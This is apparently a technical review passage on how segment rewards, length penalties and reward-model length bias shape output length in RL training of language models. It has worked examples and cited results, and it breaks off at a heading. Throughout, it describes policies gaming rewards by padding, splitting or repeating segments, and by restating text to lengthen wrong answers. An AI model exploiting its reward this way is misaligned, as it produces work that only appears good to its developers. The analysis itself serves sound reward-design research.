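These imitation tasks had no separate final score. In language-model training, a final score discourages stalling only weakly when the discount factor γ is 1, because a correct answer earns the same score after 40 segments as after 4. The policy can collect the segment bonuses first and the final score afterwards, as long as it finishes before the length limit.

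The problem persists in rewards that language models write. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. They call one of the two most common failures reward flooding. They argue that a bonus repeated at every step is more of a problem than a one-time bonus for a milestone, because an agent can keep collecting the repeated bonus and so may favour a longer attempt. A one-time bonus can still change which attempts the agent prefers. The argument is theoretical. They don't report episode lengths, and they say their claims do not cover reinforcement learning from human feedback.

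Their results also show why developers accept the risk. In a puzzle where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, PPO succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with only the final reward and 97.6 per cent with an intermediate reward that a language model had revised after short test runs. In an easier world with a strip of lava, success fell from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent with a reward function written in one attempt, although results varied widely between runs. One of their automatic warnings fires when the shaped (intermediate) reward averages above 0.5 while fewer than 20 per cent of attempts succeed. It gives false alarms in some environments, but developers can easily make the same comparison for a language model by plotting the segment rewards and the final score separately.

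### Splitting and repeating

The policy often controls where segments begin and end, so it can collect more reward by dividing the same text into more segments. Suppose each paragraph counts as a segment and earns 0.08. A 600-token solution in six paragraphs earns 0.48. If the policy splits each paragraph in two, and each half scores as well as the whole did, the same words earn 0.96. The token count barely changes, so a developer who tracks only average length in tokens would miss this. A negative bonus instead encourages the policy to combine several steps into one segment.

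One defence is to set segment boundaries by a rule the policy cannot easily influence. The text could be cut every 50 tokens, but the total bonus would then grow with the number of tokens, so the policy could raise its reward by padding. Yin and colleagues' method bases boundaries on the uncertainty of a frozen model. These are harder to manipulate than line breaks, though a policy could still learn to write text that produces more of them.

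Repetition is harder to prevent. A process reward model that judges only whether a step is correct won't penalize a correct step for appearing twice. Subtracting the average bonus from every segment's reward doesn't always prevent repetition either. Suppose segments receive 0.08 on average but a restatement of the problem receives 0.12. After the subtraction, the average bonus is zero, but each restatement still receives 0.04. The stopping condition depends on the best bonus available for the next segment, which can be well above the average. If the final score doesn't change as the output gets longer, the policy gains by restating the problem until it nearly reaches the length limit.

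Capping the number of rewarded segments limits how much the reward lengthens outputs. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models exploiting rewards meant to encourage longer and more complex reasoning. Its reward for reasoning actions rises with the number of actions in a solution only up to a preset maximum. In the example with b = 0.08, a cap at six segments moves the best length from 7 to 6, because the seventh segment lowers the final score and no longer earns a reward. The cap doesn't change the incentive to add segments below it, so a developer has to know roughly how many segments a good answer needs, which varies by prompt.

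### Sum, average and minimum

The stopping condition assumes that the combined score is the sum of the segment rewards. A developer can combine the rewards in other ways, and each creates its own incentive for output length. The table shows how several changes to an output affect its combined score, starting from four segments that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7.

| Change | Sum | Average | Minimum |
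|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Add a routine segment scoring 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Add a difficult segment scoring 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Split the best segment into two that score 0.9 each | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Repeat the best segment five more times | 7.5 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Leave out the worst segment | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.7 |

With a sum, every segment that scores above zero pays, including the bad ones.

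The average of the segment scores stays between the lowest and highest scores at any length, so its weight relative to the final score stays steady. An extra segment raises the average only if it scores above the current average. This removes the general reward for length, but the policy can still dilute a weak step by adding easy ones. It can also raise the average by leaving out the difficult part of an argument or by stopping after a strong opening. Which of these happens depends on whether the policy can readily produce easy segments and whether the final score drops when the hard part is missing.

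Using the minimum segment score removes the gain from splitting or repeating segments, at least when those segments already score well. Adding a segment can lower the minimum but never raise it, which favours shorter outputs. If each segment independently has a 5 per cent chance of scoring below 0.5, an output with five segments has a 77 per cent chance of avoiding such a score, compared with 36 per cent for an output with 20 segments. A policy trained on the minimum, the rule that *Stop Summation* adopts, therefore has an incentive to skip risky steps or combine them with safer ones in the same segment, and the final score must provide the incentive to write those steps. Errors by the process reward model also matter more under this rule, because one wrongly low score sets the minimum for the whole output.

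### Charging for length

The obvious fix is to keep the sum and add a length penalty. In the running example, a penalty of 0.08 per segment exactly offsets the bonus of 0.08 and returns the best length to 5.

The best length stays there only while the average bonus stays at 0.08. Training reinforces segments that score well, so the average bonus should rise. If it reaches 0.16, the net bonus is 0.08 again and the best length returns to 7. A developer could subtract 0.16 per segment from the beginning, but the net bonus would then start at −0.08 and the policy would first learn to stop after three segments. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that the classical guarantees for extra rewards cover fixed signals, while in current systems both the learner and its guidance change during training.

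Subtracting the same penalty per segment on every prompt can also have the unwanted effect of lengthening answers to easy problems and shortening answers to hard ones. This happens because steps in easy problems usually score higher. Suppose the average bonus per segment is 0.12 on an easy problem and 0.04 on a hard one, and the penalty is 0.08 on both. The best length then increases by one segment on the easy problem and decreases by one on the hard problem. Recalculating the penalty for each prompt from the average bonus in the current group of samples would fix both faults, but it would not stop the policy from repeating its best-scoring segment.

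### What penalties have done in training

Any test of a length penalty needs a control without one, because length can change for other reasons. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, two models were trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no intermediate rewards or reward for length. Both lengthened their reasoning until it reached the 16,000-token context limit, and accuracy then fell because so many outputs were cut off. In another run, a model's outputs shrank and then grew again, but never beyond their original length, and the policy moved closer to the original model as they grew. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty was pulling the policy back towards the original model.

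A length-dependent reward replaced the plain one to stabilise output length. It gave shorter correct answers a higher reward than longer ones. It also penalised shorter wrong answers more, which was meant to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was unlikely to be right. The whole reward still came only at the end and set no target length. Training became more stable and accuracy improved.

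With enough training, though, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches. The stopping condition explains this even without a segment bonus. For a wrong answer, R(K) rose with length, so continuing increased the reward whatever the extra text contained. The incentive to continue was greatest when the model got few answers right, which was also when the repetition penalty had to be strongest.

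Adding the repetition penalty made outputs shorter and improved performance on test problems. This is good evidence that some of the added length was useless, although a penalty on repeated wording would not catch a policy that restated a step in different words. Gao and colleagues tested penalties on synthetic solutions to look for weaknesses of this kind.

When the same study set the length-based reward so that longer correct answers earned more, output length grew explosively. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also lengthened outputs. The study compares this to risk aversion, since the model must be more confident in an answer before stopping is worthwhile.

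Most of the recent penalties are based on the number of tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long (2026)* gives the standard form, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1 minus a small penalty per token. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 4,000 scores 0.6. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is lower than a wrong answer, so the penalty per token has to be small enough that the longest answers the task needs still score above 0. According to the paper, simply mixing such a penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem.

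*Know When to Stop (2026)* argues that token counts penalise all length equally, including reasoning that a complex problem needs. This is a fair criticism of a fixed penalty per token, but less fair to some of the methods the paper lists, such as Dr. GRPO, which corrects how training averages over tokens and has no length penalty.

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, tested whether penalising segments works better than penalising tokens. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a correctness check as the final score. Their method, Group Relative Segment Penalization, divides the reasoning at certain keywords and sorts the segments into five groups by length. It penalises an output for having more segments in each group than other attempts at the same problem. The penalty is slightly larger for short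 segments than for long ones, because in the four reasoning models they examined, failed solutions had more segments than successful ones and the excess was greatest among short segments. An output whose segment count is one standard deviation above average in all five groups loses only 0.0275, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

They compared it with two existing penalties on token length. LCPO multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that depends on length, while O1-Pruner adds a separate length term. The results below are from training with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

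| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Average segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.81 | 3,513 | 26.7 |
| LCPO (tokens) | 63.89 | 5,009 | 142.1 |
| O1-Pruner (tokens) | 62.59 | 3,477 | 52.0 |
| Song and colleagues (segments) | 64.72 | 3,477 | 21.1 |

The token penalties produced far more segments, most of them short, and with LCPO the outputs were 43 per cent longer than with no penalty. Song and colleagues think that penalising tokens interferes with learning from the correctness reward, and that the model maintains its accuracy by taking many short steps. The way tokens are counted would not predict this, since splitting a solution saves no tokens, and they did not test their explanation separately.

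The segment penalty kept nearly all the accuracy but shortened outputs very little. With REINFORCE, it cut the number of segments by 21 per cent but the number of tokens by only 1 per cent, so the average segment must have grown. A penalty on each segment should have this effect because it encourages the model to merge segments. With GRPO, it cut tokens by 6 per cent and accuracy fell by 0.28 points. On the hardest set of problems, the token reductions were somewhat larger, at 5 per cent with REINFORCE and 8 per cent with GRPO, but on the easiest set the REINFORCE model's answers got longer. The paper calls its method the best on both accuracy and efficiency, but this is true only in comparison with the other penalties, and O1-Pruner matched it on tokens under REINFORCE.

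Because the method finds segments by keyword, a policy could in principle avoid the penalty by dropping the keywords. Song and colleagues also placed segment boundaries where the model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. This gave 64.91 per cent accuracy at 3,415 tokens, slightly better than using keywords on both measures, so the result does not seem to depend on the keywords.

In experiments by Song and colleagues, a difference of only 20 per cent between the largest and smallest segment weights was enough to change how the model divided up its reasoning, at least under REINFORCE. With the original weights, segments became longer while whole outputs became shorter. When the weights were reversed so that they favoured short segments, accuracy and output length both rose quickly, and then accuracy collapsed as the model moved to ever shorter segments. GRPO was more stable and did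 not collapse with either set of weights.

Length penalties work well when there is a natural reference for how long an answer should be. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video. Their final score compared the list with labels chosen by people and ignored synonyms, so an extra word could match another label, and a redundant one lowered the score only a little. The lists grew long and repetitive. The researchers then multiplied the score by a factor that falls once the list has more words than the human labels. If people gave three labels and the model gives six, the three versions they tried multiply the score by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists. Performance was 67.60 with the strictest version, 67.79 with the middle one and 68.05 with the mildest, against 68.39 without a penalty. They advise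 against the strictest because it also degraded the reward during training. These small drops probably overstate the harm, since the metric favours longer lists.

A mathematical solution has no such list of labels to count, so *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2026)* uses the median length of the model's own correct answers in each group as its reference. It penalizes only outputs longer than this, in proportion to the excess, and puts most of the penalty on steps that contributed little progress. If the median is 1,000 tokens and the penalty strength is 0.2, an output of 1,500 tokens loses 0.1 in total. When no attempt is correct, the reference becomes the longest attempt, so no output is penalized and the model can still think longer about problems it can't yet solve. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one adapts to each problem's difficulty and to the policy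 as it changes. But about half the correct answers in a group will usually be longer than the median even when all of them are concise, so the pressure to shorten outputs never quite stops, and the rewards for progress have to keep useful steps from disappearing.

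## How does a reward model's own preference for long answers add to the effect?

In the examples so far, the final score was highest at the length the task needed, and only the segment rewards pulled the policy away from it. But learned reward models often score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. This bias makes the highest-scoring length longer than the task needs, even before a developer adds any segment reward. Most of the evidence comes from training with a learned final score.

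### How the bias gets into a reward model

People who compare two answers choose the longer one somewhat more often. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer answer won in three sets of comparisons. It won 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, where people judged answers to general questions, and 59.6 per cent in Stack, where upvotes ranked answers to technical questions. It won 63.1 per cent of the time in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad replies.

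These imbalances are small, but the reward models trained on them relied heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice 61.5 per cent of the time, only about six percentage points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

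Reward models probably learn to prefer long answers because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers over several passes through the training data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. A small number of easy pairs may therefore shape the whole reward model.

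Singhal and colleagues tested whether imbalance in the data was the only cause of the preference for length by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The results were mixed. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, close to chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, and a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. The automatic judges preferred these shorter answers 57 per cent of the time.

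### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and a learned final score, then sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide. Comparing scores within each bin, before and after training, shows how much the reward rose at a given length. In a second experiment they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

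reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Language models simulating human judges compared each trained model with its starting point.

| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
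| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement. The larger figure for Stack in the fourth column may be partly an artefact, because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The judges' own preference for long answers can't fully explain the effect. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent. Training on the length formula gave shorter answers, at 118 tokens, but a higher win rate of 56 per cent. The KL penalty seems to matter, since without it the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate dropped to 53 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model reaches the target length by writing more descriptively.

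Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, reported weaker correlations on Anthropic's dialogue data. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.26 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca. The researchers trained each reward model together with a much smaller one that received a noisy version of the text, hoping the small model would absorb the simple length pattern, and then discarded the small model. The correlations fell to 0.24, 0.24 and 0.14.

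The strength of the correlation between score and length did not predict how much outputs grew. PPO lengthened outputs by only 2 per cent for the BLOOMZ model, whose reward model had the strongest correlation, and by 34 per cent for the Alpaca model, whose reward model had the weakest. With the corrected reward model, the Alpaca outputs grew by 14 per cent. A correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, but the incentive to write more depends on how steeply it rises and how easily the policy can produce longer text that the reward model still scores highly.

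### Where newer reward models stand

Length bias persists, but in some newer reward models it has changed direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was the shorter or the wordier version.

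None of the five reward models did. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite fault, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

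A simple correlation between length and score would have missed the reversal. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, one of the overcorrected models still gave longer answers higher scores overall, with a rank correlation of 0.27. This is compatible with the reversal if the better answers in that benchmark also tend to be longer. Only a test that adds words while keeping the answer equally correct can separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

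Training on a learned reward can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled rewards to counter length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement required almost none of the extra text. Some of the growth may have come from the way GRPO averages its loss.

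### Three ways to correct the reward model

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead measure how the bias varies with length. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. Finally, they train the reward model further to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. In this last stage they alternate between the two models, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the small network's predictions stay accurate as the bias changes.

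The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases declining slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

The correction lowered the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and raised it from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues used the corrected reward model to relabel pairs of answers and trained a policy directly on the preferred ones, without running PPO. The policy's answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 when the reward model was uncorrected, and its win rate after adjusting for length rose from 58.6 to 62.2 per cent.

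Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, remove the length preference and then put part of it back, depending on the question. Their reward model has three outputs. One scores quality, and training pushes its correlation with length towards zero. Another scores length, and training pushes its correlation with length up. The third reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

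score = quality + weight(prompt) × length score

On WebGPT, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the adaptive reward model reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.02 and raised accuracy slightly, from 62.2 to 63.2 per cent. ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length and discards the length score, reduced accuracy to 57.9 per cent. After PPO, the average answer grew from 198 tokens to 261 with the ordinary reward model, 228 with the adaptive one and 206 with ODIN. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive model's answers in 37 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 28 per cent, and the rest were ties.

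Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, ask how a reward model would have scored the same content at a different length. They took pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details.

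They then scored the pairs again with the lengths matched. If the reward model reversed its choice in more than half of these comparisons, they counted the original choice as length-biased. By this measure, 47 per cent of the 49,861 original choices were length-biased. This figure overstates how common length bias is in general, because the sample included only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.

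One correction for this bias adds two kinds of example to the reward model's training data for each biased pair. Suppose the reward model chose a long answer A over a short answer B, but chose B once A had been cut to B's length. The new examples train it to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to an answer of the same length as A with worse content. A policy trained with PPO on the corrected reward model wrote answers 45 per cent shorter than one trained on the original, and its length-adjusted win rate was 37.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent.

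The corrected reward model did less well when tested directly. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25 to 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. It had stopped favouring the long answer but still could not tell which answer was better. The labels on the new pairs came from a model's reversals, and no person confirmed them.

### When a long answer deserves its score

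All these methods depend on a judgement about how much of the link between length and score is an error. A request to explain something in detail deserves a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic taste hot. Bu and colleagues argue that earlier corrections lost accuracy because they treated both kinds of question alike. On pairs where length seemed to matter to people, the error rate was 45 per cent for ODIN, 30 per cent for the adaptive method and 19 per cent for the uncorrected reward model. But they identified these pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so the test does not show that the questions themselves called for different lengths. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that the correlation between length and score should be exactly zero.

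*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests a length-bias correction at several strengths. It turns the predictions of PPO's critic network into a reward for mathematics problems, and separates the length bias in those predictions from a part of the length trend that is not bias. Without correction, this reward favoured short answers, and training shortened outputs by 35.2 per cent. With the full correction, outputs grew by 33.6 per cent. Two intermediate strengths changed length by −4.2 and +12.8 per cent. Completely removing a measured bias can therefore create a similarly strong incentive in the opposite direction.

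A correction can also shift the problem to something other than length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a learned final score, with and without a per-token penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. This is probably partly because hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. The reward model was also among those that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise wordiness in mathematics, so the length penalty may have targeted a bias that earlier training had already reversed.

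Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates the length trend from answers of similar length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. The same-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training with GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

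### The same bias in scorers of single steps

Segment rewards can have their own length bias. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models give higher scores to longer reasoning steps. They lengthened the steps of existing solutions by writing each step twice or by having a DeepSeek model rephrase it in more words without correcting any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 rewritten steps, 95.3 per cent kept their meaning. The process reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

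Their correction uses a second, smaller model that learns to estimate the bias. As in the method of Shen and colleagues, it sees a noisy version of the text, so that it picks up wordiness and little of the reasoning. The corrected score of a step is

r × s − c × s − α × length

where r is the original score, s is the small model's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, and c and α set the strength of the correction. The middle term removes what the small model attributes to wordy style, and the last is an ordinary length penalty. In the full version, the two models train together, with one pushed to ignore length and the other to track it.

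To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues had each scorer choose one solution to a problem from eight originals and eight lengthened copies. In the results below, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, and the problems came from MATH500, a standard test set.

| Scorer | Accuracy of chosen solution (%) | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8 | 556 |
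| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 45.8 | 436 |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 43.0 | 595 |
| Full correction | 49.2 | 313 |

Methods designed for whole answers worked poorly in this setting, and the one from Bu and colleagues made both accuracy and length worse. The drop in length would probably be smaller with ordinary solutions, because half the choices were deliberately padded. A version of the correction that leaves the original scorer unchanged raised average accuracy in eight of nine combinations of other scorers and solution generators, though sometimes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

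Zheng and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model was more accurate and wrote shorter outputs than one trained on the uncorrected scores. This is the most direct evidence that bias in a step scorer affects the policy trained on its scores, although it comes from a single small model.

### How the biases add

Take the earlier example, where the final score for K segments is 1 − 0.02(K − 5)² and each segment earns a bonus of 0.08. The best length is 7 segments. Now suppose that the reward model also adds 0.04 for every segment, whatever it contains. The policy receives

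1 − 0.02(K − 5)² + 0.04K + 0.08K

The two amounts act as a single bonus of 0.12, so the best length becomes 5 + 25 × 0.12 = 8. The table shows the result of correcting one source or both. The last column measures real quality as the final score without the reward model's bias.

| Sources corrected | Total bonus per segment | Best length | Quality at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 8 | 0.82 |
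| Reward model only | 0.08 | 7 | 0.92 |
| Segment bonus only | 0.04 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

The reward model's length bias alone lowers quality by 0.02, and the segment bonus alone lowers it by 0.08. Together they lower it by 0.18, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best length. A bias that seems harmless in ordinary training can therefore do more damage once a developer adds segment rewards.

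The segment bonuses and the reward model's preference for long answers are added separately to the total reward, so correcting one leaves the other. A better reward model still leaves 0.08K from the segment bonuses, and subtracting the average segment bonus still leaves 0.04K from the reward model. Output length alone isn't enough to tell which source is responsible, because the policy is trained only on their sum.

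The sources can also mask each other. If an overcorrected reward model subtracts 0.08 per segment, it cancels the segment bonus and outputs stay at five segments. A developer who then repairs the reward model would see outputs grow to seven segments, and might wrongly blame the repair instead of the segment bonus.

A length bias in the step scorer adds a third term. If the scorer gives a little extra reward for each token in a step, summing the step scores gives that extra reward for every token in the output. The policy can increase this reward by padding existing steps, so limiting the number of rewarded steps would not prevent it. Averaging the step scores instead of summing them would still reward longer steps.

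In practice, the two biases are unlikely to add this simply at every length. The curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted was nearly flat beyond 100 tokens, whereas a segment bonus keeps accumulating for as long as the policy generates text. The segment bonus could therefore be the larger problem in long outputs, even if the reward model's bias dominates in short ones.

Limiting the final score has a similar effect. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that PPO training against ODIN still raised the reward while the win rate fell. They recommend passing the final score through a curve that levels off at 1, so that each further gain on the reward model counts for less. This would shrink the reward for extra length once an answer scores well. Segment bonuses that don't pass through the curve would keep their full value and so make up a larger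 share of the incentive.

None of the studies described here varies the two sources independently, so the figures for their combined effect are calculated rather than measured. A direct test would need four training runs from the same starting model, one with no corrections, one with only the reward model corrected, one with only the segment bonus corrected, and one with both corrected. If the effects add, correcting both should shorten outputs by the sum of the two separate reductions.

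## What happens when human-preference rewards are given segment by segment?

People can point out which sentence of an answer is wrong or irrelevant, as well as which of two answers they prefer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, turned such judgments into rewards for parts of an answer and combined them with a score for the whole answer. They also removed the rewards one at a time, so their results show how each one affects output length.

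### Relevance, factuality and completeness

The policy answered factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support; and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence, which ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence. The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers, gives the whole answer one number, which serves as the final score.

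PPO then receives this reward at token t:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) × 1[segment j of model k ends at t] − β log [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)]

The index k runs over the three reward models, and j runs over the segments that each model scores. The square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term is the KL penalty, with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. The weights w are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

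Wu and colleagues tried three weights for the relevance reward and kept the weights of the other two rewards fixed. They report average lengths without a unit, but the unit is probably tokens, because they limited outputs to 200 tokens.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Sub-sentences scored relevant (%) | Sentences scored factual (%) | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.23 |
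| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.24 |

Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. On a separate set of questions, answers averaged 96.7 before training and 101.8 after it with all three reward models. Without the relevance model, they averaged 179.3, close to the limit, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, the average fell to 78.1, and the policy gave direct answers with more invented facts. Without the completeness model, the average was 93.9. The relevance rewards therefore shortened answers, while the factuality and completeness rewards lengthened them.

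The reason is less certain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model may penalise background information, which would lead the policy to draw less on the passages. Of the 30 examples they read by hand, 24 fitted the pattern they expected, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Their scores suggest that nearly all the extra text in the longer answers earned +1 for factuality but −1 for relevance. If sub-sentences are about equally long at all three weights, multiplying the average length by the share scored relevant estimates the amount of relevant text. From the highest relevance weight to the lowest, this gives 48, 51 and 47, which is almost no change. The same calculation for factuality gives 57, 81 and 94. An extra sentence that is accurate but irrelevant and has two sub-sentences would earn 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3 at the highest relevance weight, −0.1 at the middle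 one and +0.1 at the lowest. This agrees with the measured lengths, although it is an inference from averages.

At the highest weight, the average sub-sentence received a positive relevance reward, yet the answers were the shortest. The average includes the direct answer to the question, which the relevance model nearly always scored as relevant, but whether the model continues depends on the reward the next sub-sentence would receive.

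Wu and colleagues also trained a policy on a single score learned from comparisons of whole answers. Annotators preferred the policy with three rewards in 30.5 per cent of cases and the single-score policy in 24.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Narrower questions may be easier for a reward model to learn, since the completeness model ranked 70.9 per cent of pairs correctly and the overall preference model 57.2 per cent. The comparison does not include the length of the single-score policy's answers, so it does not show whether adding segment rewards lengthened answers overall.

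### Learning segment scores from whole answers

Most preference datasets contain no labels for individual sentences, so Yin and colleagues learned segment scores from about 700,000 comparisons between whole answers.

Their method starts a new segment where the next token is hard to predict, which it measures by the entropy of the starting model's probabilities p for all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

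Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A token starts a new segment if the entropy at its position exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of an even choice among about six tokens. For their comparisons, Yin and colleagues trained a token-level reward model with a cutoff of 0, which makes every token a segment, and a whole-answer reward model with a cutoff of 1,000, which makes the whole answer one segment.

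The reward model scores each segment based on the prompt and the text before it, and learns by comparing the average segment scores of a preferred and a rejected answer. Yin and colleagues chose the average after seeing examples where the preferred answers contained key phrases that the rejected ones lacked. They say that other datasets may need a different way of combining the scores.

PPO trains more stably when rewards have a consistent scale, so most implementations subtract a mean from the reward and divide by a standard deviation. A single mean does not suit segments, because opening phrases such as greetings tend to score lower than later text. Yin and colleagues scored 60,000 example comparisons and fitted the mean as a function of position:

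Mean(p) = w log p + b

Here p is the segment's number divided by the total number of segments, and a second formula of the same form gives the standard deviation. For example, if w is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the expected score is −0.32 a tenth of the way through the answer and 0.6 at the end, and the average over the whole answer is about 0.2. A greeting that scores −0.3 a tenth of the way through is normal for its position. Subtracting the overall average would change its score to −0.5 and discourage greetings, while subtracting the expected score leaves about 0.02.

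Finally, the method divides each normalised score evenly among the segment's tokens.

### An average for the reward model, a sum for the policy

The reward model was trained to compare average segment scores, but the policy maximises the sum of the segment scores minus the KL penalty (β = 0.01). There is no separate final score.

Adding a positive constant to every segment score leaves comparisons of average scores unchanged but raises the sum more for longer answers. The preference data therefore do not establish whether another ordinary segment should raise or lower the policy's reward.

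Whether segment rewards favour longer answers depends on the normaliser, which subtracts the expected score. A typical segment then earns about zero, as long as the policy's text resembles the calibration examples. If training makes typical segments better than those examples, each one earns a positive reward and longer answers gain an advantage. Yin and colleagues do not report average normalised scores during training, so the size of this incentive is unknown.

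### Lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0

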